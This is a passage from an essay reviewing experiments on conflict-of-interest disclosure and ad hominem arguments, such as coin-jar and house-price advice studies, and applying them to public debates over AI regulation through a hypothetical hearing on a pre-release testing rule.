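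### When disclosure makes advice worse

People who disclose a conflict of interest may also change what they say. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The experimenters divided 147 students into advisers, who could examine each jar closely, and guessers, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Each guesser received a written suggestion from an adviser and earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. About half of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses read a note in large type explaining how the adviser was paid.

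| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration, from about $3.30 above what they privately believed to about $7.10. The guessers made some allowance for this, but their errors still grew.

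Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advice got worse. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate more to compensate. The adviser may also feel that exaggerating is fair once the listener has been warned, which they call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) describes their later experiments on both mechanisms.

In the coin experiment, people tended to underestimate the value of the coins in the jars, which averaged $18.16, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers whose conflict was secret suggested about $31,000 more than they privately believed, and those who had to disclose it suggested about $52,000 more. Guessers departed from the advice by about $26,000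 when they knew about the conflict, compared with $11,000 when they did not. This was still too little to offset the more inflated advice, and guessers earned $0.87 per house with disclosure, compared with $1.37 without it.

People find it hard to ignore a number even after a clear warning. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high. The warning had no detectable effect on how far the suggestion shifted their answers.

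Disclosure may work better outside the laboratory. Cain thinks it should help people who know from experience how much to discount conflicted advice, such as institutional investors. Cain and Banker (*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, 2020) acknowledge that experimental results are mixed and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can limit the harm. But they argue that disclosure has done best in experiments that made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. They still think disclosed conflicts are dangerous in medicine, where much bias is unintentional. Deck and Tracy (*Keeping a Clean Reputation*) added reputations to the coin-jar experiment. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

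A legislator who hears every year from the same lobbyists, and from their opponents, is better placed than the guessers in Cain's study to judge how much to discount a claim. A newspaper reader is more like those guessers. Such a reader could have learned from a note about World Labs to treat Fei-Fei Li's forecasts with caution, but would still not have known how much to discount them. Disclosure is therefore more useful for choosing which claims to check than for deciding how much to discount them. A commentator who opens an essay with a list of investments may also feel freer to exaggerate afterward.

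These findings are not a reason to keep ties secret. The guessers in the house experiment earned the most, $1.86 per house, when their advisers had no reason to inflate the price. Removing the conflict worked better than hiding or disclosing it, which is a point in favour of SB 1047's ban on board members with financial interests.

### Do listeners reason as the model recommends?

Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, asked whether people respond to personal attacks as probability theory prescribes. Thirty-two psychology students read short dialogues and rated how convinced one of the speakers ought to be. In one dialogue, a woman recommends a building contractor, and a critic points out that her father-in-law owns the company. Across all dialogues, average belief in the disputed claim fell from 0.50 to 0.37 after the attack.

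Their model is similar to the one used earlier, except that an unreliable speaker is equally likely to assert a claim or deny it. It predicts that an attack will have less effect on a listener who already has good reasons for the belief. Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.5, then becomes nearly certain after hearing it from a source they trust almost completely. If they then learn that the source has only an even chance of being reliable, their belief should fall to 0.75. If they had started at 0.8, because they already knew a good deal about the subject, it should fall only to 0.92. This is why a patient who is advised to stop smoking shouldn't much care that their doctor smokes.

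The students' answers fitted the model well. But the sample was small, and Oaksford and Hahn calculated the listener's original belief from the model instead of asking about it, which made a good fit easier to obtain. They also assumed that unreliable speakers guess at random, which suits ignorance better than shareholding. Someone who owns shares leans towards one answer, so their word deserves less weight than a random guesser's. If an expert has a 50% chance of being unreliable and is otherwise right 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.9 for the guesser and 1.5 for the shareholder.

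Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, report that people are "extremely sensitive" to whether an attack is relevant to the truth of a claim. The researchers doubt that jurors could suppress this sensitivity if a judge told them to ignore a witness's bad character. A moderator who asks an audience to ignore a speaker's investments would probably have little success either.

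Listeners can also dislike an argument and still find it persuasive. Oaksford and Hahn describe earlier experiments by van Eemeren and colleagues, in which people rated personal attacks as less reasonable than a legitimate criticism, especially in scientific discussions. In Oaksford and Hahn's own experiment, pointing out a family tie was about as convincing as the legitimate criticism. The participants and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that public disapproval won't stop personal attacks from working.

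### Disputes between experts, and the missing AI experiment

In disputes over AI, audiences usually hear from two people who disagree, and either may have a tie. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested a similar situation in Australia. People read 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. The second scientist sometimes worked for a company with a stake in the dispute, such as a maker of weight-loss pills, or had a rival theory to defend.

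The critic's vested interest affected how much a sample of 105 students believed the original claim. It had little effect on 110 people recruited online or 105 members of the general public. All three groups responded to whether the critic was an expert in the right subject. The articles named the critic's employer without comment, so this may be another case of people overlooking a tie because nobody pointed it out.

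No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated how a financial tie affects the credibility of AI company staff, investors or their critics. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which Americans viewed AI scientists with more suspicion than climate scientists or scientists as a whole, mainly because of concern about unintended consequences. The surveys did not vary who paid the scientists, so they can't show how an accusation about money affects trust.

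Researchers could easily show people the same statement about AI risk, with or without disclosing that the speaker owns shares in an AI company, and with or without a supporting argument that readers could check. If the disclosure made people discount the statement as much with the argument as without it, they would be letting the tie count against an argument that doesn't depend on it. Barnes and colleagues could not test this, because the scientists in their study never gave any arguments.

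### Why accusations spread

If the result from Barnes and colleagues applies to public debate, a critic can damage a claim as much by naming the speaker's employer as by finding a real flaw, and with much less work. For example, answering Li's claim about the kill switch required reading the bill and comparing its drafts, whereas a critic could find a16z's investment in her company with one search and point it out in one sentence.

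The accusation can also be reused. Correcting Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals doesn't rebut his claims about jobs or war, but "he invests in AI" can be raised against every essay he writes. His own remark that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" can be reused in the same way. Barnes and colleagues mention an estimate that 91% of anti-vaccine websites accuse biomedical researchers of conflicts of interest. Vaccines work even though some of those researchers do have conflicts, which help make the accusation convincing.

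Accusing a skeptic of bias may even discourage the critic from looking for an answer to the skeptic's claim. If the audience no longer trusts the skeptic, the critic gains little from a technical reply that few people will follow. The accusation then spreads whether or not anyone has answered the claim, and people who repeat it may believe that somebody has.

A good reply to this complaint is that most audiences cannot check technical claims and need cues about sources. Oaksford and Hahn cite Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud. An outsider had little chance of uncovering it from the accounts, so information about Madoff's character would have been highly relevant.

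This reply justifies mentioning ties, but not treating them as the only cue. People who need cues should also use the others on Goldman's list, especially track records. Critics who can check a claim have less excuse for pointing out only the tie, because their audience can't check the claim and relies on them to do so.

### One claim about a safety rule, answered twice

A hypothetical rule would require AI developers to give outside testers 30 days with a new model before releasing it. At a public hearing, an investor named Rivera says the rule would delay urgent security repairs by a month. A listener who has not read the rule had thought such a delay as likely as not. After hearing Rivera, the listener puts the probability at 0.8, the same as if a disinterested expert had made the claim.

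Okafor, who supports the rule, replies only that Rivera owns shares in three AI companies. The listener thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Rivera would have made the claim regardless, and sensibly lowers the probability that the rule would delay repairs to 0.68. But the listener still thinks a delay is probable, and has learned nothing about what the rule requires.

Okafor could have said the same thing if Rivera had been right, because the shares exist either way. A shrewd listener might wonder whether Okafor brought up the shares for lack of a better answer. Rivera can reply that a charity worried about AI pays Okafor's salary. The hearing could continue like this without anyone looking at the rule.

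Now suppose Okafor mentions the shares, says they are a reason to check Rivera's claim, and then reads out a clause exempting updates that only fix a security flaw. Okafor adds that updates that also give the model new abilities would have to wait, so Rivera is right about those.

The listener now knows that Rivera's claim is false for simple repairs and true for mixed updates. The listener's estimate of the probability that the rule would delay a simple repair should fall from 0.8 to nearly zero, much further than the accusation moved it. The listener doesn't have to trust Okafor either, since anyone at the hearing can read the clause. The shares still give the listener some reason to ask what else Rivera may have left out.

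Rivera might reply that companies nearly always combine repairs with new features, so the exemption would seldom apply. That could be a serious problem with the rule, and the companies' published release notes would help show whether she is right.
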